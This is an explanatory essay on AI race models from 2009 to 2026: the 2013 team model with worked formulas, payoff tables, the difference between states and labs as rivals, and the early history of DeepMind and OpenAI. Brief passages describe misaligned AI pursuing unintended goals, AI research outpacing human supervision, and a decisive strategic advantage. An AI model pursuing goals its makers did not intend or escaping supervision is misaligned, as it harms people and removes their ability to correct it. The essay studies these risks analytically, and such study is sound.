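# From rival labs to rival nations: how the players in AI race analysis changed

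## What a race model is, and who the players can be

A race model is a simplified account, often mathematical, of rivals who trade safety for speed to finish first. Researchers have applied such models to AI since at least 2013, mostly to work out when competition pushes developers to take risks that none of them would take without rivals. Around 2014 to 2017, analysts usually took the rivals to be companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. By 2024 they usually meant the United States and China, though much of the math stayed the same.

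The finishing line is normally artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each use their own definition in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, but most include human-level performance across a broad range of tasks and some degree of autonomy. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

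In an intelligence explosion, one quick route from AGI to superintelligence, AI systems take over AI research and build better systems, which do the research faster still. A small lead at the start of that loop could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The main danger is misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Such a system could do great harm without being hostile, just by using up resources that people need.

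### The parts of a model

The players are whoever makes the choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) refers to them only as "teams". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has two profit-maximising firms, while *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, has two countries. Each player has one set of preferences and acts on them consistently, which is a big assumption about a company and a bigger one about a country. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), whose players in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* are two states, acknowledge that an American governing party facing an election every four years may choose what keeps it in power over what serves the nation in the long run.

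The prize is what finishing first is worth, but the gap between first and second usually matters more. Abraham and colleagues give the winner a payoff A and the loser a smaller but positive payoff B, since the loser can adopt the technology later. Roussel and colleagues use a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all). Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finishing line. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and both earn more if they advance equally. Two firms can therefore both gain from a race that neither wins, which is impossible for two states in a winner-takes-all contest. Analysts disagree about how close the real contest comes to winner-takes-all. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not allow a state to disarm a well-prepared nuclear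 rival, so even an enormous lead might not bring domination.

Players also choose between speed and safety. In the RAND model, a country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from risk mitigation. Roussel and colleagues let a state pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose any speed from zero to the maximum at every moment, and can stop and start again.

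The danger falls on every player, including careful ones. In the RAND model, both countries suffer a loss c if either one accelerates. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a safety threshold, which represents things like the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Disaster can strike whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold, and the risk tends to grow with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

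Last comes what each player knows. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards and are ignorant only of each other's current choice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other's progress, and in one variant new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed period. A longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks ranks can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. (Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals' capabilities could increase the danger, so the effect of openness depends on what the players can do with the information.)

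### Nash equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

To solve a model, researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for every player. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In it, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

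The RAND race model has the same structure for some values of its parameters. If both players move at the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower player's chance drops to x, which is below one half. Take a winner's payoff of 10, a loser's payoff of 2, x equal to one quarter and a shared cost of 1. These numbers are only an illustration. The expected payoffs, with Player 1's first, are:

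| | Player 2 keeps baseline pace | Player 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps baseline pace** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Player 1 accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Player 2 keeps to the baseline, Player 1 gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If Player 2 accelerates, Player 1 gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by holding back. Player 1 therefore does better by accelerating in either case, and so does Player 2. Both accelerate and get 5, although they would each have got 6 if both had held back. In general, this happens when (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating against a rival who holds back, is greater than c, the cost of accelerating. Here the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2 and the cost is 1.

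If the shared cost rises to 3, sprinting against a careful rival yields 5, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium too, because it yields 3 while being the only careful player yields 1. Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt. Each side wants to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma" of this sort. They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to raise the risks of great power war and loss of control.

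*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models a race in which nobody builds superintelligence if both sides pause. In this model, the game changes when the probability of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent; if it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The harm from losing the race does not affect the threshold. In the RAND model it does, through A − B, because one country is certain to build AGI even if both go slowly. Much of the disagreement over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma comes from this difference in what "holding back" means.

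*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper, is more pessimistic. It concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to race, because the same term appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. In the table above, the term cancels only in the right-hand column, where Player 2 has accelerated and Player 1 bears the shared cost whatever it does. While Player 2 is still holding back, Player 1 can prevent the danger by holding back too, so the cost does not cancel. The paper's result therefore holds only if one player's restraint does not reduce the danger.

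Fudenberg and Koh's firms and Roussel and colleagues' states behave similarly. For the firms, racing is the equilibrium when the danger is low, racing and restraint are both possible in a middle band, and only restraint is possible when the danger is high. Roussel and colleagues' formulas give the same three bands for two evenly matched states. With a winner-takes-all prize and little technological uncertainty, racing is the only stable outcome until catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above roughly 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between those two thresholds, the outcome depends on trust.

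### What a state can do that a company cannot

Given results like these, researchers have often treated the players as interchangeable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper, restates the 2013 team model with firms as the players. Fudenberg and Koh remark in a footnote that their results about firms might also apply to competition between the United States and China. That is possible, but a state has moves that these models leave out, and some of them change the game more than any adjustment to the payoffs would.

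Within the limits set by its laws and courts, a state can demand information from the companies on its territory, require them to fill its orders first, forbid a project, or buy or seize the whole business. A company can take over a rival only if the rival's owners sell and regulators allow it. A state can therefore turn several players in a race model into one, with pooled computing power and no domestic competitor. Abraham and colleagues simply assume that countries set priorities and their companies follow.

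States can also spy with little risk of punishment. An employee who steals a competitor's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, risks prison, and the company that benefits risks ruinous damages. But a government will not hand over an intelligence officer who stole the same file from abroad on its orders. The victim's government can respond with indictments or sanctions, which do some harm but seldom deter spying. So a lead that looks safe against commercial rivals may not be safe against a foreign government.

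The starkest difference is that states can use force. Players in most race models can speed up or slow down, but a state can also try to set its rival back by cyberattack or by bombing data centres. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars before because they feared a rival's decisive gain in power. But the researchers find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research.

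Governments can also make treaties and require everyone under their jurisdiction to comply, whereas an agreement between companies binds only the companies that signed it. Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of adversaries accepting restraint. Tax revenue can keep a government project going for decades without a paying customer. Governments can also use taxes and subsidies to change the payoffs of every company in the country, making it more expensive to rush or cheaper to work on safety, which companies can't do to their competitors.

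### What a company faces that a state does not

A company's money comes from customers, lenders and investors, and investors can leave. Roughly 40 percent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI by July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A chief executive who proposes to stop for a year has to explain the pause to those shareholders. Fudenberg and Koh's model represents this kind of impatience with the discount rate, the rate at which a firm marks down future profits, and a higher rate favours racing. Firms in the model also count only their own lost profits from a disaster. If firms cared about the harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier to sustain. Katzke and Futerman's states, by contrast, put survival first, so in theory a state should fear catastrophe more than a company does, though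 governments may not behave that way.

Antitrust law is also an obstacle to cooperation between labs, though not to two governments negotiating a treaty. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts ordinarily condemn deals between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a formal pause among the leading American labs could fall into that category. Pleading safety may not help, because the Supreme Court rejected that defence from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The commitments, notification, verification and penalties that would make a pause work are also excellent evidence of an illegal agreement. Antitrust law hinders smaller forms of cooperation as well. An article in Just Security describes in-house lawyers who cannot clear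 researchers to contact their counterparts at other labs about security problems.

Felstead's cleanest remedy is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. The largest difference between companies and nations as players is that a company has a government above it. According to Axios, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 accepting that no lab could slow down alone and urging Washington to back an international framework. In the payoff table, a 3-point government fine for accelerating would reduce the 7 to a 4 and the 5 to a 2. Both players would then do best at the baseline pace whatever the other did, so the dilemma would disappear without either having to trust the other.

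Nobody can levy that fine on the United States or China. Rendall and colleagues argue that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom but struggles beyond the borders of a sovereign state. Voluntary schemes face the same problem. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, a 2026 paper, lists among its open problems that national AI programmes could bypass the voluntary regulator on which its scheme relies. The two kinds of race also overlap. American labs that would welcome a law binding all of them still worry about Chinese labs it would not reach. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, even propose a "cartel" of states and companies that would enforce standards to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI.

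Some results about racing labs follow only from the structure of the game, and those should also apply to governments. Others may not, because they depend on unstated assumptions about the players, such as that they cannot bomb each other, that they have shareholders, or that they can ask someone more powerful to step in.

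## 2009–2013: From rival states to unnamed teams

The earliest work on AI races was about governments. Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) addressed a dispute over regulation. Several authors wanted to slow AI development to allow more time to make it safe. Enthusiasts for the "Singularity", another name for an intelligence explosion, replied that this would fail because countries compete, and whatever one restricted, another would allow. Some added that attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had also failed. Shulman discussed how AI differs from nuclear weapons, and therefore how far that history applies to AI.

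In April 2011, Shulman and Armstrong published an extended abstract for a longer paper on the same comparison. Here the states undercut each other's rules, and they also race to build AI themselves because they expect it to bring overwhelming military power.

### An AI Manhattan Project

Shulman and Armstrong worried more about the military effect of faster research after an intelligence explosion than about AI weapons such as drones. A state that lagged slightly in drone warfare could still deter its enemies with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But a government might launch an "AI Manhattan Project" to get sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years, and use it to speed up technological progress in general. If progress became a hundred times faster, a rival six months behind would be trailing by fifty years of progress at the old pace. Shulman and Armstrong argued that a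 lead of many technological generations was much more likely than a lead of one to let a state safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals.

To judge whether a government could get months ahead, they looked at the first five nuclear powers, which tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union took four years to catch up with the United States, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. In AI, a much shorter lead might be enough for the leader to secure a monopoly on the technology, with far less spending and loss of life than it would have taken the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly after 1949.

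Those dates are weak evidence about AI. A country that steals a bomb design still has to produce uranium or plutonium, which takes years, while stolen software can run as soon as the thief has enough computers. It is also doubtful that a technological lead would let a country disarm a nuclear power, as Fearon later argued.

Shulman and Armstrong thought the outcome might be irreversible, because a state with a monopoly on an intelligence explosion could use it to entrench itself. They mention permanent totalitarianism as one possibility. They still gave accidents special attention, because an AI disaster could leave nobody alive to rebuild. But a government that expects losing the race to mean permanent domination by a rival may consider that almost as bad as a disaster, which gives it a strong motive to take risks.

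### Accidents, and why a treaty would be hard to check

Shulman and Armstrong thought that developers could very probably avoid accidents with plenty of time and careful, centralised work, but an arms race might not leave them enough time. Everyone would share the risk of an accident, while the winner would get the benefits of finishing first. More computing power, for example, would let AI systems work much faster or in far greater numbers, which would speed up progress but leave people unable to supervise the systems in detail. The lead would also tend to go to whichever powers had the most optimistic estimates of the danger or cared least about it.

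The nuclear precedent is little help in predicting whether governments would hold back, because leaders never had to decide whether to accept a serious risk of human extinction to get a decisive weapon. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and a formal analysis after the tests confirmed it.

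Shulman and Armstrong argue that states have better reasons to reach an agreement on AI than on nuclear weapons. Existing nuclear powers can deter a new one and protect their allies. But a state that develops AI capable of an intelligence explosion endangers every other state, even if it never uses the AI as a weapon. An AI agreement would be hard to verify, because AI research needed only skilled people and computing hardware, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout the territory of every member state. Violations would also be hard to punish, because a state that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be too strong for sanctions to hurt.

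If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could enforce safety rules on everyone and take the next steps slowly. Other states would then have to trust the enforcers, who could themselves become totalitarian. A commenter on Brian Tomasik's 2013 essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* said that Shulman's 2009 paper had suggested lie detection and other transparency measures, but was unsure that governments would tolerate them.

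In the same discussion, James Miller quoted scenarios from his book *Singularity Rising* in which an American president addresses the generals. In one, the president decides against mutual monitoring because each side would build a fake AI programme for the other to watch. In another, the president orders the bombing of Chinese laboratories that are on course to finish a few months early. In the most extreme scenario, China's AI has a 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity and American spies can't find the programme, so the president decides to use a thousand hydrogen bombs, concluding that killing over a billion people is the safer option. Miller thought rival nations might understand the danger and desperately want an agreement, yet fail to reach one because of a prisoner's dilemma.

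Tomasik also quotes a footnote in which the philosopher David Chalmers describes a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They considered whether the American government might try to prevent an intelligence explosion because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would make a foreign power more likely to build the AI first.

Some of this now looks dated. One of Miller's Chinese programmes consists of twenty software engineers, whom no spy could easily find. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes compute (chips, data centres and electricity) as the main input of a leading lab. Inspectors are much more likely to find a data centre than a room of programmers. But the worry about punishing a state that has already won does not depend on how much hardware that state needed.

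Companies had a small part in these early discussions. A reader commenting on the 2011 abstract asked whether "a corporate arms race also deserves consideration" and mentioned IBM. The abstract had appeared on the website of a planned book. The book, published as *Singularity Hypotheses*, included a chapter by Miller on the incentives of a business that might bring about a singularity, but none by Shulman and Armstrong.

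### The team model of 2013

In October 2013, Armstrong and Shulman published a race model with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Armstrong and colleagues don't specify whether their "teams" are companies, universities or countries. They mention nations only once, when they suggest building trust "between nations and groups". The model has five ingredients:

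- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, or skill at building AI. Each team gets its capability at random, and every value between 0 and µ is equally likely.
- **µ** is the highest possible capability. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When µ is small, cutting corners makes more difference.
- **s** is the safety level that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
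- **e** is enmity, or how bad a team finds a rival's successful AI, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as an AI disaster).

A team's score is its capability c minus its level of precautions s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0.5, a rival's success is worth half as much as the team's own. The model excludes enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

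They then worked out the Nash equilibrium for three different assumptions about what the teams know.

**No information.** No team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, because research groups know what staff and money they have but not how hard AI will turn out to be. In equilibrium, all teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains εse/µ. On the other hand, it might have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. That costs it ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives:

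s = µ/(en) if µ is less than en; otherwise s = 1

The risk of disaster is 1 − s. It rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important.

**Private information.** Each team knows its own capability but not anyone else's. Less capable teams then take bigger risks. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, and the most capable team still wins. The average risk of disaster is:

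1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is less than en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ)

With **public information**, every team knows every team's capability, so the leader only has to worry about the team in second place. Suppose e is 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.2 in capability and chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up can win by reducing its own safety to just under 0.4, and winning is then worth almost 0.4 to it. Losing is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it will overtake. To prevent this, the leader has to reduce its safety to 0.4. The runner-up would then have to reduce its own to just under 0.2 to win, so winning would be worth just under 0.2. Losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

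### Five teams

For example, there might be five teams, with e = 0.5 and µ = 1. With no information, en is 2.5, so every team chooses a safety level of 1/2.5 = 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 0.60. With private information, en − e + 1 is 3, and the risk is 1 − 5/(6 × 3), or about 0.72. With public information, the leader is ahead by 1/6 on average. Dividing this lead by 0.5 gives an average safety level of about one third, so the risk is about 0.67.

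The other rows of this table come from the same formulas, with one number changed each time:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1** | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| **Three teams instead of five** | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| **e = 1** | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| **e = 0.1** | 0 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| **µ = 3** | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

In every case, the most capable team still wins, so cutting corners adds danger without changing who finishes first.

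Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could change µ much, since it depends on the technology, except by favouring lines of research where risk-taking brings little advantage. They were more hopeful about reducing enmity by having teams share discoveries or agree on common aims, which they summed up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs". They also wanted to encourage teams to merge. Merging usually makes the race safer, but with private information and e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ is above about 3.8. When skill matters that much, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

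Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. Their abstract says the danger increases the more teams know, but this doesn't always hold in their formulas. Having no information is always safest, but public information is safer than private information in the five-team example and more dangerous when µ is 3. With private information, a team takes big risks only if its own capability is low, and it is unlikely that all five teams will be weak. With public information, even a very capable leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than all five teams being weak. When the paper was published in *AI and Society* in 2016, the abstract included a new caution that the results would point towards safer development if they persisted in more realistic models.

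Teams in the 2013 model can see how far ahead a rival is, but they have no access to its findings, so they can close the gap only by taking more risk. In an idealised version of open source that Gan analyses, by contrast, every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can get ahead, so they all slow down to the pace they would have chosen together.

### From the 2011 model to the 2013 model

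Shulman and Armstrong had said in 2011 that their full paper would contain a simple game-theoretic model, and had listed four things on which the risk of catastrophe would depend. Each has a rough counterpart in the model of 2013:

| Announced in 2011 | Counterpart in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Number of competitors | Number of teams, n |
| Random noise in development times | Random capability between 0 and µ |
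| Exchange rate between risk and speed | One unit of safety costs one unit of score; µ determines how much that matters |
| Strength of the preference for being first to develop safe AI | Enmity, e |

The 2011 list doesn't exactly match the 2013 model. Noise in development times would presumably surprise the competitors, but with private or public information, the 2013 teams know their capabilities before they choose a safety level. The single parameter µ sets both the spread of capabilities and the value of cutting corners. The 2011 list also leaves out what each team knows about the others, although this factor led to the finding that most surprised the authors.

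The 2013 paper shares two authors with the 2011 abstract, so some resemblance is to be expected. But it cites neither the abstract nor Shulman's 2009 paper, and it doesn't explain the choice of the word "teams". Perhaps the aim was just a more general model. The paper says its model could apply to any technology race with a large advantage for whoever finishes first.

### What went missing with the word "state"

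The states described in 2011 could spy on a rival, join forces with it, sign a treaty with it or, after an intelligence explosion, disarm it. A team in this model can only choose how careful to be. Its capability is fixed from the start, so it can't steal anyone's work. It also has no means of attack, so all of Miller's presidents would have to give the same order to hurry.

Treaties almost disappear as well. Armstrong and colleagues say that better coordination might allow agreements to move away from the Nash equilibrium, but their model has no inspectors or penalties. Their warning that information can increase risk is therefore a poor guide to arms control. In the five-team example, inspectors who only reported each team's capability would increase the risk from 0.60 to 0.67. If they could also make sure that every team kept its safety level at 1, the risk would be zero, and the most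 capable team would still win. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong wanted monitoring for this second purpose, to enforce an agreement.

The meaning of a large lead changes too. In 2011, it was a threat to everyone else, because the leader could use it to disarm them. In the 2013 model, a large lead makes the race safer, because a leader that is ahead by at least e can be completely safe without losing. Shulman and Armstrong had also noted that a dominant power might be able to "go slow", but they had asked what else it might do with its dominance. The team model ends when the first AI either works or causes a disaster, so e has to account for what the winner does afterwards. It should be close to 1 if the rival is likely to set up a permanent dictatorship, and much lower if the rival is likely to sell a popular product.

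The model also uses the same e for every pair of teams, so it can't represent a race between two allies and a country they both fear. The paper mentions different levels of enmity as a possible refinement. The teams can't disagree about the danger either, because they all know that a safety level of 0.4 means a 60 percent chance of disaster. The model therefore leaves out the 2011 concern that the most optimistic competitor would take the lead. That concern applies to companies as much as to governments, so the shift away from states doesn't by itself explain why it was dropped.

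Finally, the team model has only one level of actor, so it leaves out governments that could take over a team's work and, when the team is a state, companies that might refuse to cooperate with it. By contrast, in the 2011 analysis, states had strong incentives to control any system capable of an intelligence explosion, which assumes that somebody else might build it.

Because the players have so few features, later researchers could easily make them more specific. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* recast the teams as firms and kept only the version of the model with public information. Gan cites the model as a forerunner of work on three competing labs, while Roussel and colleagues cite it in a paper about states. The same formulas can describe two governments or a dozen companies, with different values of n and e. In the five-team example with public information, increasing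 e from 0.1 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from 22 to 83 percent.

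## 2014–2017: DeepMind, OpenAI and the race between labs

A few months after Armstrong and colleagues published their team model, companies began a contest that seemed to fit it. In January 2014, Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind, a British AI start-up led by Demis Hassabis. According to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), reports put the price at between $400 million and $500 million. Kopytoff (2014), in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, described a purely commercial race, suggesting that the deal could help Google predict what its users wanted and fend off competitors.

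Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had tried to buy DeepMind too. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about DeepMind, Hassabis hoped to manage the risks of AI by gathering the best developers in a single team with no rivals to race. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX and heard its plans. They then backed a rival lab, OpenAI, and Hassabis felt double-crossed.

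### The founders' emails

OpenAI's early emails became public because Musk sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines the court documents with messages that OpenAI published itself. In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the court dismissed his claims without deciding whether they were right, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The record is incomplete because each side had reasons to release the emails that helped its case, but it shows what the founders told each other at the time.

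In May 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Four years earlier, Shulman and Armstrong had used almost the same phrase for a government programme. In Altman's version, the government's only job was to regulate. A month later, he proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires should decide how to use the technology whenever it wasn't obvious what would be best for the world.

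Musk gave a more personal explanation at the trial, testifying that OpenAI exists because Larry Page of Google called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). By Musk's account, Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia, and used the word when Musk worried that Page wasn't taking the risks seriously. Musk also testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

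OpenAI launched in December 2015, and its founders kept worrying about Google. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

By 2017, OpenAI's founders were also worried about each other. They were discussing a for-profit company because a non-profit seemed unable to raise enough money. Musk wanted to control the company at first, with his share of the votes later falling to about a quarter on a sixteen-seat board. A week after he set out these terms, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it unwise to build a company in which Musk could do the same. Musk broke off the talks that day and left the board in February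 2018.

The team model can represent the founders' fear of DeepMind as high enmity, but not their fear of Musk, because it gives a team's own success a value of 1 no matter who ends up in charge of the team.

### Bostrom on collaboration and openness

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of an AI race to a much wider audience, including Musk and Altman. He wrote about "projects", which could belong to companies or countries. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to his section on collaboration, summarises his argument that collaboration would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety for speed and would slow progress, leaving more time to respond. Collaboration would also prevent other damage from the rivalry, spread ideas about safety and lead to a fairer division of the benefits.

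Bostrom wanted collaboration to start early, before anyone knew who stood to gain most, though few people would think it important then. As a first step, he proposed a "common good principle" that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He also considered an international project, which might need to be almost completely isolated from the outside world for security. One reader, a software developer, objected that small, close-knit teams write the best software and that large international projects tend to run late and over budget.

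The guide includes a different objection from the policy researcher Miles Brundage. He pointed out that an AI arms race was already under way, and that such races can come from competition between firms, national security programmes or both. He doubted that Bostrom's simple model fitted any of these cases well.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) names the leading developers of the time. It lists Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as companies that published much of their research, and mentions that OpenAI had made openness part of its brand. Baidu is Chinese, but the list does not distinguish it from the American companies.

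Bostrom expected openness to make the race closer, because labs with the same algorithms would differ mainly in their computing power and data. He also expected it to give small groups a better chance. In a simple model he describes in a note, building AI takes several key ideas, and a larger group finds each idea sooner. If a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding any given idea within some period, ten researchers working together have a 65 percent chance. If AI needs five ideas and everyone works in secret, the group has about a 12 percent chance of finding them all and the lone researcher has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If four of the ideas are already public, the group's chance rises to 65 percent and the lone researcher's to 10 percent.

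### What the lab picture took for granted

People who saw the race as a contest between labs usually assumed governments were not paying attention. Musk testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. But according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer asked whether anybody else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. Bostrom's 2017 paper did mention that governments might take over leading projects. OpenAI's founders came closest to that idea in July 2017, after reading a newspaper story about China's plans for AI. Musk warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed, and sketched a path for OpenAI from non-profit to company to "Government project (when: ??)".

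They also assumed that there were few serious contestants. In 2016, Sutskever thought that ideas from top researchers mattered more than large clusters of computers, which would have left room for small newcomers. But by July 2017, he told Musk that hardware was the limiting factor. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors (the chips used to train AI). He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI labs, had around 100,000 and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000.

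Another assumption was that the leaders of the labs knew each other and took misalignment seriously. This was partly true. Hassabis had invited Musk to join his safety board, and Bostrom thanks Hassabis and DeepMind's other two founders in his paper for their comments. But Musk's account of Page suggests that Page, who ran DeepMind's parent company, was much less worried. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called Musk's fears "hysterical", according to a journalist's message in the email archive. Hassabis also discovered that leaders who knew each other did not necessarily trust each other.

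Finally, the labs competed for staff and could use each other's research, although they were supposed to compete only by building faster. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was "planning to go to war" against it. He expected DeepMind to make large job offers to OpenAI's staff, and he responded by raising their pay. Both labs published their work, so neither needed to steal much. In 2017, Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies parkour. The following year, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher at Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI's open research might be helping Google "for free".

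Together with the team model, this picture led to five conclusions about how to make a race safer.

### Fewer contestants are safer

In the team model, the risk of disaster usually rises with the number of teams, because each has a smaller chance of winning by skill alone. Bostrom adds that a large group of competitors will find it harder to agree on restraint, and that a large enough group will probably include someone willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each lab independently has a 10 percent chance of being that reckless, the chance of at least one reckless lab is 27 percent with three labs and 65 percent with ten.

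OpenAI's founders deliberately added another lab to the race because they thought a single dominant lab was the greater danger. Brockman also argued, in answers he drafted for *Wired* in 2016, that many AI agents with similar capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. Bostrom was sceptical because AIs based on the same published code might all have the same flaw. He also thought competition among AIs would not necessarily help people, since competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them.

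However, Bostrom accepted that a closer race would make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. The case for fewer contestants is therefore strongest as a way to prevent accidents. Someone who mainly fears dictatorship could reasonably want more contestants.

### Less hostility is safer

A lab that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to beat that rival. Bostrom suggested that labs could buy shares in each other, run joint research projects, promise to collaborate, and appoint a neutral third party to monitor their progress.

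Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, explain why even selfish competitors might agree to share. While nobody knows who will win, a promise to divide the gains insures each competitor against losing. They argue that most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of none. This argument may be less persuasive to founders of AI companies than to most people.

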